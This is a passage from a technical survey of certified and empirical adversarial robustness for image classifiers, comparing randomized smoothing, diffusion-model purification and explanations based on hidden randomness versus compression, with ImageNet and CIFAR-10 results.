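The usual score is certified accuracy, the share of test images that get the right label and a provable radius of at least a given size. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at an l2 radius of 0.5, 37% at 1 and 12% at 3, with pixel values on a 0 to 1 scale. A perturbation of length 1 could change a single value from black to white, or a thousand values by 8/255 each.

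### A diffusion model as the denoiser

Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, so p is low for them and the radius is small or zero. Cohen and colleagues trained their classifiers on noisy images. Salman and colleagues (2020) instead put a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier, a method they called denoised smoothing. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues then used a ready-made diffusion model as the denoiser in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022).

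The method requires few new steps. For a noise level σ, the defender finds the time at which (1 − α)/α equals σ², multiplies the noisy image by √α, and passes it to the diffusion model. Because diffusion models work on the −1 to 1 scale, the defender halves the resulting radius to express it on the 0 to 1 scale. The customary noise levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 also use the 0 to 1 scale. On the usual schedule they correspond to t = 0.14, 0.26 and 0.40, so smoothing generally uses more noise than DiffPure does on CIFAR-10.

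Carlini and colleagues certified 71.1% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5 without further training either of the two published models, 14 percentage points above the best earlier result. The share fell to 54.3% at radius 1, 38.1% at 1.5, 29.5% at 2 and 13.1% at 3, where the method did worse than classifiers trained specially on noisy images. On CIFAR-10, after some further training of the classifier on denoised images, they certified 79.3% at radius 0.25, 65.5% at 0.5, 48.7% at 0.75 and 35.5% at 1.

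Unlike DiffPure, the purifier used by Carlini and colleagues evaluates the network once and takes its best guess at the clean image, without running the reverse process step by step. They found that classifiers recognise these one-shot images better, although they are blurry. The full random process produces sharper images, but at high noise it tends to "hallucinate" details that belong to another class. They attribute this to the fresh noise added at each step, which destroys information about the original. Their comparison with a deterministic sampler supports this explanation by showing that many steps do no harm in themselves. With noise of 1.0 on CIFAR-10, an ordinary classifier recognised 35.8% of one-shot images and 53.8% of images from the many-step deterministic process.

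Raising the noise level σ increases the certified radius for a given p, but p falls as the noise obscures the image. On ImageNet, the share of images certified at radius 0.5 dropped from 71.1% at σ = 0.25 to 67.8% at σ = 0.5 and 50.0% at σ = 1.0, but of these three levels, only σ = 1.0 could certify a radius of 2.

### Certified results in 2025 and 2026

Several groups have since tried to raise p without changing the theorem. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) merged the denoiser and the classifier into one network. They trained it to give matching internal representations to images at neighbouring noise levels, then to predict the label directly from the noisy image. The network certified 64.0% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5 and 32.6% at radius 2, in under two minutes per image.

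They also reran older methods with a moderate-sized classifier, and the method of Carlini and colleagues then certified 61.0% of images at radius 0.5 instead of 71.1%. The strength of the original classifier probably accounted for a good part of the higher figure. DensePure, the method of Xiao and colleagues, runs the random reverse process several times on each noisy copy and takes a vote. With five votes, it certified 64.6% at radius 0.5 but only 38.4% at radius 1, and needed 52 minutes per image. With a single vote, it did worse than one-shot denoising. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) attributes this to the extra variance from the additional denoising steps.

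In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) kept the one-shot denoiser but changed how the classifier was trained. A denoiser that misjudges the noise returns an image slightly unlike any photograph. They searched for the noise that made these errors most misleading to the classifier, then trained the classifier on the resulting images. On ImageNet, certified accuracy was 74% at radius 0.5, 64% at 1 and 29% at 3, compared with 68%, 59% and 22% for the fine-tuned version of the older method. The improvement appears at all three radii, but its size is uncertain because each method was tested on only 100 images, which gives each figure a standard error of four or five percentage points.

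Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, let the noise level σ vary from image to image. The proof behind randomized smoothing assumes that an image and its attacked copy receive the same σ, and an attacker might be able to change which σ is chosen. They prove that σ only needs to stay constant within the certified region. A second smoothed classifier picks σ and certifies that its choice will not change, and the final radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' radii. On ImageNet they certified 60.6% of images at radius 0.5 and 17.0% at radius 2. A fixed σ of 0.5 certified 64.4% at radius 0.5 but none at radius 2. The method's advantage is that one system covers both small and large radii.

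An alternative to smoothing uses no noise. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds networks whose output can never move further than their input does. The gap between the leading class's score and its rivals' scores then gives a radius with certainty and without voting. The largest model, with two billion parameters, certified 22.4% of ImageNet images at radius 1.

| ImageNet, certified accuracy at l2 radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
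|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% |
| Lei, Berner and colleagues | 64.0% | 51.2% | 40.0% | 32.6% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% |
| Sun and colleagues | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |
| Hu and colleagues, without noise | – | 22.4% | – | – |

### Per-pixel budgets need far more noise

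All these radii are l2 lengths, and the longest perturbation within the usual CIFAR-10 budget has length 1.74. To cover it when p is 0.9, the noise must satisfy

σ = 1.74 / 1.28 ≈ 1.36

on the 0 to 1 scale. The standard deviation of the noise would exceed the whole distance from black to white. The defender can use less noise only if the classifier is more reliable: p would have to be 0.96 at σ = 1.0, and 0.99975 at σ = 0.5, which allows one error in about 4,000 noisy copies. Actual systems are nowhere near this. When Sun and colleagues reran the method of Carlini and colleagues on CIFAR-10 with noise of 1.0 and no further training, it certified 7.3% of images at radius 1.75. Their own method reached 8.8%.

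One might hope that some other kind of noise would suit per-pixel budgets better. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, show that there is little to gain from any noise that is independent, symmetric, continuous and identically distributed across the d values of an image. Their proof considers a classifier that looks only at the sum of all the pixel values. An attacker who adds ε to every value shifts the sum by εd. The noise in the sum has a standard deviation of only σ√d, since independent errors partly cancel. The shift therefore outgrows the noise as images get larger, and the largest per-pixel change that the defender can certify for all classifiers is at most

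(σ / (2√2 · √d)) · (1/√(1 − p₁) + 1/√p₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two leading labels. For p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1 this comes to 2.24σ/√d, against 1.28σ/√d for Gaussian noise. Even ideal noise of this type would need a standard deviation of at least 0.78 to cover the CIFAR-10 budget. Uniform noise is worse than Gaussian noise, with a limit that shrinks in proportion to 1/d.

Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, drop the assumption of independence. They start from the fact that noise which protects every classifier must hide every permitted perturbation. If the guarantee is to hold whenever the leading label is ahead of the runner-up by more than a gap γ, then shifting the noise by any permitted δ must change its distribution by at most γ in total variation. Among the perturbations that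 a per-pixel budget allows, many are at right angles to one another and have the full length ε√d. The noise must be strong enough to hide each of them, and adding up the variance over all these directions gives an average variance per pixel value of at least

(ε²d / 800) · (1 − γ)/γ².

The same rate of growth also holds for 99% of the pixel values individually, with the variance growing in proportion to d and the standard deviation in proportion to √d. A defender therefore cannot confine the heavy noise to a small part of the image.

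This bound is weak for CIFAR-10. With ε = 8/255 and γ = 0.8, it requires a noise standard deviation of only 0.034, which any smoothing method exceeds many times over. The bound matters because the required noise grows with image size, and because it implies that dividing the Gaussian l2 radius by √d is already close to the best that random noise can do against per-pixel attacks.

Larger images need more noise for the same per-pixel budget, but Cohen and colleagues point out that larger versions of an image also tolerate more noise, since neighbouring pixels can be averaged. An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels would need σ = 9.5 to cover a budget of 8/255 at p = 0.9. Averaging blocks of seven by seven pixels reduces the photograph to 32 by 32 and σ to 1.36, the same as for CIFAR-10. The larger image therefore need not be harder to protect, provided its class is still visible at thumbnail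 size, but this noise level was already too high for most CIFAR-10 images.

Both limits concern noise that must work for all classifiers, and they arise from artificial classifiers, such as the one that only sums the pixels. A proof that used a known property of a particular denoiser could in principle certify a larger radius.

### One noisy copy or thousands

Diffusion purification usually classifies one noised and denoised copy, without a majority vote. The smoothing theorem still applies, because the bound Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s) holds for each copy separately. In the example with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, a single run on an image attacked at the edge of the radius might fail half the time, while the majority over many runs would still be right. For a single run to stay at least 80% reliable, the perturbation must be shorter than 0.22, about a third of the radius. An attacker who can submit the same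 image repeatedly also needs only one run to fail.

Purifiers still seem to withstand perturbations much larger than the provable radius. In *Beyond Classification*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025) tested one-shot diffusion denoising without voting on 224 by 224 pixel photographs, with perturbations of up to 3/255 per pixel. When they added very little noise, the classifier's accuracy fell to 46.3% under one attack and 2.2% under another. With heavy noise, roughly σ = 1.0 on the 0 to 1 scale, none of their attacks lowered accuracy much further, although the noise alone had already cut accuracy on clean images from 94.9% to 80.6%.

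The longest perturbation in that test has length 4.6. To certify robustness to it at this noise level, the classifier could make only about two errors per million noisy copies, but it misclassified nearly a fifth of clean images. The smoothing radius therefore cannot explain this result. Either the real network is much less fragile than the worst case in the proof, or the attacks were too weak to find the perturbations that would have worked. The second possibility is serious because the attacks ran for only 50 steps and computed each step from a single noisy copy.

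## The view that randomness does the work

On this view, purification resists attack because the attacker must choose a perturbation before the defender draws the noise, and a perturbation that works against one draw often fails against another. The noise would then protect the classifier by making it unpredictable, whether or not the noise also removed the perturbation.

### The same noise, two ways back

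The first evidence came from Nie and colleagues themselves, who purified CIFAR-10 images with one diffusion model and one stopping time, t* = 0.1, and changed only the reverse process. Against attacks that could change each pixel by up to 8/255, robust accuracy was 70.64% with the random reverse process and 39.86% with the deterministic one. Accuracy on clean images was similar (89.02% and 90.79%). Both versions start from the same noised images, so KL(p_t* ‖ q_t*) is the same, and the forward contraction cannot explain the 31-point gap.

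A supporter of the theorem could reply that only the random reverse process reduces the divergence further, from 0.16 to 0.013 in the earlier Gaussian example. But this reply attributes the benefit to the fresh noise added during the reverse process rather than to the forward noise. Nie and colleagues instead suggested that the deterministic version is more exposed to adaptive attacks because it brings much less randomness into the defence.

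Their comparison also included a third sampler, Langevin dynamics, which skips the forward noising and moves the input along the score for clean images, adding a little noise at each step. Although this sampler is also random, its robust accuracy was only 38.54%, so not every kind of randomness is enough. Nie and colleagues attribute the poor result to the sampler using only the score at time 0, which suits clean images better than perturbed ones.

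The 31-point gap also depends on how well the attack worked in each case. Nie and colleagues computed gradients with the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second equation along the reverse path instead of storing every step. But the gradient is only as accurate as the numerical solver, and the errors may have been worse for random paths. Liu, Liu and colleagues computed exact gradients in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024). Their attack took 20 steps, averaging the gradient over ten random runs at each step (expectation over transformation), and lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy to 55.96%.

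With these better gradients, most of the gap between samplers disappears. Liu and colleagues compared DDPM, a sampler that adds fresh noise at every reverse step, with DDIM, which adds none. Robust accuracy was 47.27% for DDPM and 42.19% for DDIM. The random and deterministic versions of EDM, a newer diffusion model, reached 62.50% and 60.45%, a difference within sampling error for a test on 1,024 images. Against attacks with an l2 budget of 0.5, DDIM did slightly better than DDPM. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) concludes more generally from such re-evaluations that a reliable test depends on good gradients.

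### Revealing the random draws

Comparing samplers cannot isolate the effect of randomness, because even the deterministic reverse process starts from random forward noise. Liu and colleagues therefore changed what the attacker knows. In the usual test, the attacker knows the diffusion model, the classifier and all their weights, but not the noise the defender will use, and has to sample fresh noise instead. Their test also gives the attacker some or all of the defender's noise, so the attacker can compute the perturbation for exactly those draws.

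| Noise known to the attacker | Robust accuracy with DDPM |
|---|---|
| None | 47.27% |
| Forward only | 45.41% |
| Reverse only | 35.25% |
| Both | 16.80% |

The forward noise is DDIM's only source of randomness. When the attacker knows that noise, robust accuracy drops from 42.19% to 4.98%, a figure that *PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, 2026) quotes.

Liu and colleagues reason that if the forward noise were the main defence, revealing it to the attacker should weaken both samplers about equally. Instead, doing so removes nearly all of DDIM's robustness but lowers DDPM's by less than two points. They conclude that these purifiers evade attacks mainly through randomness throughout the process, and remove perturbations only weakly.

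However, the table does not show that the forward noise is unimportant. DDPM loses 1.9 points when the forward noise is revealed and the reverse noise stays hidden, but 18.5 points when the attacker already knows the reverse noise. Either source can largely substitute for the other. Averaged over the two possible orders of revealing them, the forward noise accounts for about 10 points and the reverse noise for about 20.

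This result is also more closely connected to the contraction theorem than Liu and colleagues suggest, because the contraction itself depends on the noise being unknown. For an attacker who knows the forward draw, noising is a fixed, reversible rule like the drift, so it leaves the KL divergence unchanged. The theorem also assumes that the attacker chose the perturbation independently of the noise, which is no longer true here.

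Hidden randomness does not explain all of the robustness. The undefended classifier scores zero under attack, so the remaining 16.80% must have another source. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Yuezhang and Wei (2025) likewise found that 23.7% remained after they fixed the noise.

### Each draw has its own best attack

An attacker who does not know the noise can still average over many possible draws. A simple calculation shows why this only partly helps. Suppose the most damaging direction for each draw is a vector of length one, and that the directions for two different draws have a cosine similarity of c on average (1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles). If the attacker averages the directions for m draws, the result has a cosine similarity with the best direction for a new draw of about

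c / √(c + (1 − c)/m).

If c is 0.1, the similarity is 0.10 for one draw, 0.23 for ten and 0.26 for twenty, and it never exceeds 0.32. For small perturbations, even an attack averaged over unlimited draws would raise the classifier's error only about a third as fast as an attack made for the right draw.

The value of c is only an illustration, but Liu and colleagues observed the same pattern. As they averaged over more runs, the attack came to resemble the one computed with known noise and robust accuracy fell, but both changes slowed. Averaging over ten runs instead of one lowered DDPM's robust accuracy from 60.25% to 47.27%, so attacks based on a single noisy copy can make a defence look considerably more robust than it is.

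They also plotted the classifier's error, or loss, in the plane that contains both attack directions, using the first 128 test images. The loss rises steeply in the direction computed for the known noise and only gently in the averaged direction. An adversarially trained classifier's loss tends to stay fairly flat in any direction the attacker chooses. Purification leaves the steep directions in place, but the attacker cannot tell which one the next draw of noise will expose.

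In another test, the attacker knew that the noise would be one of 128 sets and averaged the attack over all of them. The loss rose much less than it did for a single known set. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that no single direction works for every draw of the noise. However, they computed each perturbation in one step and then scaled it up or down, so the test reveals little about what an attack with more steps might find. When they used 200 steps and 20 runs per step against DiffPure, its robust accuracy fell from 55.96% to 48.93%, so some of the apparent protection came from an attack that had stopped too early.

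Another way to test the idea is to add randomness and see whether robustness improves. Liu and colleagues added noisy correction steps to DiffPure's reverse process, which raised robust accuracy from 55.96% to 59.77% and lowered clean accuracy from 89.26% to 85.25%. The result fits their view, but it also fits that of Nguyen and colleagues, who add noise to the reverse steps in their own method and argue that this noise removes the perturbation in the same way as the forward noise. Extra noise could improve robustness in both ways, and accuracy figures alone are not enough to separate the two effects.

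### Training the denoiser on perturbations

If evading attacks and removing perturbations are separate abilities, it should be possible to improve removal without adding randomness. Liu and colleagues tried this with adversarial denoising diffusion training, which alternates between two steps. The first step searches for a perturbation that makes a classifier mislabel the diffusion model's one-step reconstruction of a noisy image. The second trains the diffusion model to recover the original image from a mixture of ordinary noise and that perturbation.

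Diffusion models are trained to remove Gaussian noise, which looks quite different from adversarial perturbations. Liu and colleagues therefore keep only the rank order of the perturbation's values. They draw the same number of values from a Gaussian, put the largest where the perturbation was largest, and continue down to the smallest. Training directly on per-pixel perturbations made the model noticeably worse at generating images.

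| Purifier | Robust accuracy before | Robust accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| DDIM | 42.19% | 46.48% |
| DDPM | 47.27% | 51.46% |
| DiffPure | 55.96% | 62.11% |
| EDM, random version | 62.50% | 66.41% |

Clean accuracy barely changed. Training DDPM further on clean images alone left its robust accuracy at 47.27%, so the gain came from the perturbations, not the additional training. The loss surface also became flatter. Robust accuracy rose even when the attacker knew all the noise, which is better evidence that the model had learned to remove perturbations. The size of this second gain is unclear because the figures that Hoang and colleagues list, 17.09% for the retrained DDPM and 39.16% for the retrained DDIM, may be swapped. A result of 17.09% would be almost no improvement on 16.80%.

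The benefit was much smaller on ImageNet, where robust accuracy rose from 46.92% to 48.02%. The method also loses part of the original appeal of purification, because the denoiser must now be trained on attacks. It doesn't need retraining for each classifier, though, because a denoiser trained with one classifier also improved the protection of others.

### A classifier that learns to ignore the noise

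Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, argue that training a classifier to handle randomness tends to weaken the protection that randomness provides. Random changes to the input lower a classifier's accuracy, so defenders usually retrain it on changed inputs until it copes with them. The better it copes, the closer its answers come to those it would give without the defence, a property Gao and colleagues call invariance. If the answers were the same for every input, the defence would do nothing.

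They illustrate the argument with two classes of single numbers. One class is Gaussian with mean −1, the other with mean +1, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The undefended classifier goes by the sign of the number, and is right with probability Φ(1), or 84.1%. Suppose the attacker can shift any number by 0.5. Among the numbers that the classifier got right at first, the share that it still gets right is

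Φ(0.5) / Φ(1) = 0.691 / 0.841 = 82.2%.

The defender now adds Gaussian noise with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The classes move to means of 0 and 2 and their variance doubles, but the classifier still uses the sign. The share becomes

[Φ(−0.5/√2) + Φ(1.5/√2)] / [Φ(0) + Φ(2/√2)] = 1.217 / 1.421 = 85.7%.

Retraining moves the threshold from 0 to 1, halfway between the new means, and gives

Φ(0.5/√2) / Φ(1/√2) = 0.638 / 0.760 = 83.9%.

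If the defender takes a majority vote over many noisy copies, the noise cancels out, so the vote depends only on the sign of the original number and the share returns to 82.2%.

Their theorem extends the example to any threshold position, for noise with a standard deviation of 1 and a budget of 1. As the threshold approaches its best position, the defended classifier agrees more often with the undefended one and its clean accuracy rises, but its robustness strictly falls, and voting takes both trends to their limit.

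The result depends heavily on the measure of robustness. Gao and colleagues count only the numbers that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. Robust accuracy in the diffusion purification experiments is calculated over all test images, and applying that measure to the example gives a very different result.

| Stage | Clean accuracy | Still correct under attack, among those correct before | Correct under attack, among all |
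|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Noise added | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Classifier retrained | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Majority vote | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

By the usual measure, the noise makes the classifier less robust, and retraining and voting restore the lost robustness. In the theorem's own setting, with a budget of 1, exactly half of all numbers survive the attack, both at every threshold and after voting. The robustness in the theorem is therefore 0.5 divided by the clean accuracy, so it falls only because the clean accuracy rises. Gao and colleagues acknowledge something similar when they write that the "robustness" they observe, "in an unusual meaning for this literature", results from errors that the defence introduces.

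### Whether the example fits diffusion

In an appendix, Gao and colleagues apply the argument to DiffPure. The forward process makes the classifier's outputs vary, and the reverse process removes the variation, much as retraining does. A perfect reverse process should therefore leave no protection. They could not test this prediction because attacking one batch of eight CIFAR-10 images took several hours on their hardware.

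They did test simpler defences. On CIFAR-10 they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 and tried to push images into a chosen class. The attack succeeded on 1.1% of images before the classifier had trained on noisy images and on 29.5% afterwards. But before that training, the classifier labelled only 14.7% of noisy images correctly, barely better than the 10% expected from guessing, so the attack had few correct predictions to change. After it, accuracy was 77.9%.

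The example also differs from diffusion purification in two important ways. First, it has one dimension, so an attack can only go left or right, and the best choice is the same for every draw of the noise. This leaves out the mechanism Liu and colleagues found, in which each draw has its own best attack. Second, the boundary between the classes is a single point, and averaging over symmetric noise doesn't move it. For a curved boundary in 3,072 dimensions, a majority vote generally produces a different and possibly more robust classifier.

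The larger difficulty is that invariance is defined as keeping the answer the same for every input, including attacked images. A purifier should change the answer for attacked images but not for clean ones. Hoang and colleagues built a purifier that comes close to this without any hidden randomness. It searches near the input for an image that a denoiser can reconstruct well after noise is added, and it uses the same noise samples every time. In its mildest setting, with a classifier trained partly on purified images, it kept 91.18% accuracy on clean images and 87.88% on images attacked without taking the purifier into account. Gao and colleagues themselves recommend that future defences aim for variation that affects only adversarial inputs.

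The purifier of Hoang and colleagues also bears on whether hidden randomness is necessary. In its strongest setting, it kept 69.08% robust accuracy against an attacker who knew the noise samples, compared with 16.80% for DDPM. However, the attack on DDPM was stronger. Liu and colleagues differentiated through the entire purification process, whereas Hoang and colleagues replaced their purifier's gradient with that of the identity function. An exact gradient might well lower the 69.08% figure.

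### Hidden noise as a legitimate secret

One could reasonably object that a defender is entitled to keep the noise secret, as randomized smoothing also requires. Liu and colleagues defend their test on the grounds that an attacker might learn the random number generator's seed. Hoang and colleagues concede that the setting "may be less practical", but value it because it gives a lower bound on robust accuracy and requires no averaging.

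The objection has a mathematical basis. Write L(δ, ε) for the classifier's error when the perturbation is δ and the noise is ε. An attacker who does not know the noise must choose one δ for all draws, while an attacker who knows it can choose a different δ for each. For every random defence,

max over δ of (average over ε of L) ≤ average over ε of (max over δ of L).

Suppose a defender picks at random between two classifiers, each with a weakness that the other lacks. An attacker who must choose an attack before the pick succeeds half the time, while one who knows the pick always succeeds. The 50% figure is still correct for the first attacker. Similarly, the fall from 47% to 17% does not prove that the higher figure was wrong for attackers who don't know the noise.

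However, the higher figure depends on the strength of the attack. It should be measured with the single perturbation that works best across all random draws, but current attacks can only approximate it. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* adds that a random purifier can lead to different predictions for the same image, so testing a perturbation on too few draws can distort the measured success rate.

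In a summary of their work, *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, Gao and colleagues accept that randomness hinders attackers who can only query the system a limited number of times. Except for randomized smoothing, they find no evidence that random preprocessing works against attackers who know the whole defence. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to how many random draws each prediction uses. Smoothing averages over many draws, which can flatten the loss surface, while a purifier that uses one draw keeps any steep directions in that draw's loss surface. If such a purifier took a vote over many draws, it would lose most of its unpredictability, and its robustness would depend on how well the averaged classifier withstood attack.

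## The view that the denoiser compresses nearby images together

A purifier keeps some robustness even when the attacker knows every random draw. Hidden randomness cannot explain this remaining robustness, which Yuezhang and Wei attribute to compression. For any fixed set of draws, the purifier maps an image and slightly changed copies of it to outputs that are closer together than the inputs, so the classifier receives a smaller perturbation than the attacker made. They published this account in May 2025 as *How Do Diffusion Models Improve Adversarial Robustness?* and later expanded it as *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*.

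### Purification with the draws fixed

Write ξ for all the random numbers that the purifier uses on one image. Once ξ is fixed, the purifier is an ordinary function f_ξ. For a clean image x₀ and a small perturbation δ,

f_ξ(x₀ + δ) ≈ f_ξ(x₀) + J δ.

The first term is the purified clean image, which Yuezhang and Wei call the anchor point. J is the Jacobian, the matrix that gives the change in each output value for a small change in each input value. Purification can therefore fail if the anchor already has the wrong label or if Jδ is large enough to move the output from the anchor across a class boundary.

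The contraction in the theorem of Nie and colleagues brings two distributions closer together, averaged over the noise, whereas compression brings together two neighbouring images that receive the same noise. Either can happen without the other. If an image and its attacked copy receive identical forward noise, 94.7% of the perturbation remains at t = 0.1, even though the KL divergence between the two distributions has fallen. Halving every pixel value brings all images closer together, but it leaves the KL divergence unchanged and does not help the classifier. Compression helps only if the anchors keep their classes and stay about as far from the class boundaries as the original images were.

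### Purified images lie further from the original

A common view is that purification moves an attacked image back towards the clean one. Yuezhang and Wei tested this on CIFAR-10 by measuring the l2 distance to the clean image before, during and after purification with a stopping time of 0.1. They used DDPM and a "reverse-only" version that skips the forward noise and feeds the attacked image into the reverse process.

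| Perturbation and sampler | Distance before | After forward noise | After purification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack at 8/255, DDPM | 1.08 | 8.98 | 3.65 |
| Same, averaged over draws | 1.19 | 9.00 | 3.70 |
| Attack at 8/255, reverse-only | 1.15 | – | 3.08 |
| Random, up to 8/255, DDPM | 1.00 | 8.98 | 3.60 |
| Random, up to 32/255, DDPM | 4.02 | 9.70 | 3.82 |
| Random, up to 128/255, DDPM | 16.05 | 17.62 | 9.31 |

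Purification more than triples the image's distance from the original, to 3.65. This corresponds to a typical change of about 17/255 per pixel value, twice the attacker's budget. The result is nearly the same for an attack and for random noise of similar size, so almost all of the distance comes from the anchor rather than the perturbation. Purification brings the image closer to the original only when the initial perturbation is several times larger. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, the distance grew from about 3.5 to 17.7. On CIFAR-10, a standard measure of visual similarity also fell from about 0.96 to between 0.80 and 0.87, depending on the sampler.

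These measurements show that the purifier does not restore the original image. They do not contradict the argument about distributions, because even a perfect reverse process returns a random draw from the clean images that could have led to the noised one. For an unattacked image, the original is another draw from the same set, so the mean squared distance between the two is twice the set's variance.

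### Shrinking for one draw, spreading over many

Yuezhang and Wei then purified a neighbourhood of slightly perturbed images with a radius of 1.004 and measured how far the outputs lay from their common centre. With the random draws fixed, the radius shrank to 0.241. When they purified a single image with many draws, the outputs spread to a radius of 3.282, and varying the image as well made almost no difference. Measured by variance, the draws affected the output about 170 times as much as the perturbation did.

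The directions in which the purifier moved the images followed the same pattern. Their average correlation was 0.93 for different inputs with the same draws and 0.22 for the same input with different draws.

To measure how much protection compression gives, they used the same random seeds when computing the attack and when testing it. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 23.7%. When attackers did not know the random draws, it was 71.9% under an ordinary attack and 59.3% under one that averaged over 15 draws at each step. Liu and colleagues found a similar drop when they revealed all the noise. On ImageNet, fixing the draws lowered robust accuracy from 63.7% to 29.5%. The ImageNet attack replaced the purifier's gradient with that of the identity function because the full gradient required too much computation, so a better attack would probably lower the figure further.

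The CIFAR-10 figure is based on 1,000 images and the ImageNet figure on only 200. The CIFAR-10 attack used full gradients but took only 40 steps, each a thirtieth of the budget. A pixel value could move a total of at most 1.33 times the budget, so a value pushed the wrong way early on might never reach the opposite limit. A longer attack could well lower the 23.7%.

The gap between 59.3% and 23.7% is due to hidden draws. Yuezhang and Wei found that perturbations computed for two different sets of draws had a cosine similarity of only 0.08. An attack averaged over draws had a similarity of 0.17 with the best attack for the actual draws. The earlier formula for averaged attacks gives 0.22 for a similarity of 0.08 and 15 draws, so the real attack was somewhat less aligned with the best attack than that simple calculation suggests.

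They explain why a perturbation's direction matters so much with a geometric model, in which a perturbation fools the classifier if its component along a certain adversarial direction exceeds a threshold, regardless of its components in other directions. They tested this on the undefended classifier by gradually turning random perturbations of fixed length towards the adversarial direction. Accuracy usually fell from 75% to 25% within about a ninth of the turn, a sharp drop that fits a threshold.

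This model also casts doubt on the idea that forward noise alone stops an image from fooling the classifier. If the images that fool a classifier form broad, continuous regions, adding a little Gaussian noise will rarely move an image out of one. As with the smoothing radius, only the noise along the perturbation's direction matters, and at t = 0.1 a perturbation of length 1.08 is more than six times the standard deviation of that noise.

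### More compression, more robustness

Yuezhang and Wei define the compression rate as the distance between two outputs divided by the distance between the two inputs, with the draws fixed:

compression rate = ‖f_ξ(x₀ + δ) − f_ξ(x₀)‖ / ‖δ‖.

A lower rate means stronger compression. They estimate the average rate with random perturbations, which requires no gradients, and compare it with robust accuracy against an attacker who knows the random draws. In the table, DDIM is the sampler with a deterministic reverse process.

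| Noise level t* | DDPM: rate | DDPM: robust accuracy | Reverse-only: rate | Reverse-only: robust accuracy | DDIM: rate | DDIM: robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.552 | 0.1% | 0.461 | 0.6% | 0.641 | 0.1% |
| 0.02 | 0.420 | 1.0% | 0.355 | 3.5% | 0.499 | 0.4% |
| 0.05 | 0.299 | 8.6% | 0.248 | 18.5% | 0.364 | 2.2% |
| 0.10 | 0.231 | 23.7% | 0.195 | 34.9% | 0.281 | 10.9% |
| 0.15 | 0.201 | 35.3% | 0.177 | 43.0% | 0.241 | 15.6% |

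Across all 15 settings, robust accuracy rises as the compression rate falls, with two small exceptions. Most of the gain comes once the rate drops below about 0.3. A rate of 0.42 removes more than half of a random perturbation but gives almost no robustness.

The shape of this curve comes from the classifier. At a compression rate of 0.231, an attack of 8/255 reaches the classifier as a perturbation of about 1.8/255. Yuezhang and Wei therefore measured each image's threshold, the smallest perturbation that fools the undefended classifier, and predicted that the image would survive if this threshold was above the compressed budget. Using thresholds measured at the purified clean images, they predicted robust accuracies of 26.0% for DDPM, 40.9% for reverse-only and 10.6% for DDIM. The accuracies under attack were 23.7%, 34.9% and 10.9%.

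This is better evidence than a correlation, since the prediction did not use the robustness of any purifier, but it does not prove that compression causes the robustness. The three samplers share one diffusion model and one classifier, and more noise changes other things besides the compression rate, including how much class information survives. The figures at t* = 0.15 are also less certain than the rest, because the attacker has to compute gradients through 150 forward and 150 reverse steps. If those gradients become unreliable, the purifier will look more robust than it is. For ImageNet, Yuezhang and Wei have only predictions so far, of 42.2% for DDPM and 0.5% for a fast sampler that compresses images much less.

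### Two results that closeness does not explain

The reverse-only sampler is the most robust at every noise level in the table. It adds no forward noise, so the theorem of Nie and colleagues does not apply to it, yet at t* = 0.1 it keeps 34.9% robust accuracy, compared with 23.7% for the full procedure. The comparison shows that the robustness left after the draws are revealed does not depend on forward noise. A supporter of the theorem could fairly object that the test is one-sided, because forward noise cannot bring the two distributions together for any sampler when the attacker knows the draws. The comparison therefore leaves open whether forward noise helps when the draws are secret.

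Yuezhang and Wei also measured how close the distribution of purified images was to that of clean images. They used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the means and covariances of features that an image-recognition network extracts from two collections. If this closeness protected the classifier, a lower FID should go with higher robust accuracy.

| Sampler at t* = 0.1 | FID to clean images | Robust accuracy, draws known |
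|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 0.140 | 23.7% |
| DDIM | 0.145 | 10.9% |
| Reverse-only | 0.184 | 34.9% |

The first version of their paper describes DDIM as the sampler that reduces FID most and protects least. The fuller figures in the revision put DDPM slightly ahead on FID, so that claim no longer holds exactly. The table still fits poorly with the closeness argument, because the most robust sampler produces the outputs furthest from the clean distribution, and two samplers with almost equal FID differ by a factor of two in robustness. Within the reverse-only sampler, raising the noise level from 0.02 to 0.15 increases FID from 0.150 to 0.201, while robust accuracy rises from 3.5% to 43.0%.

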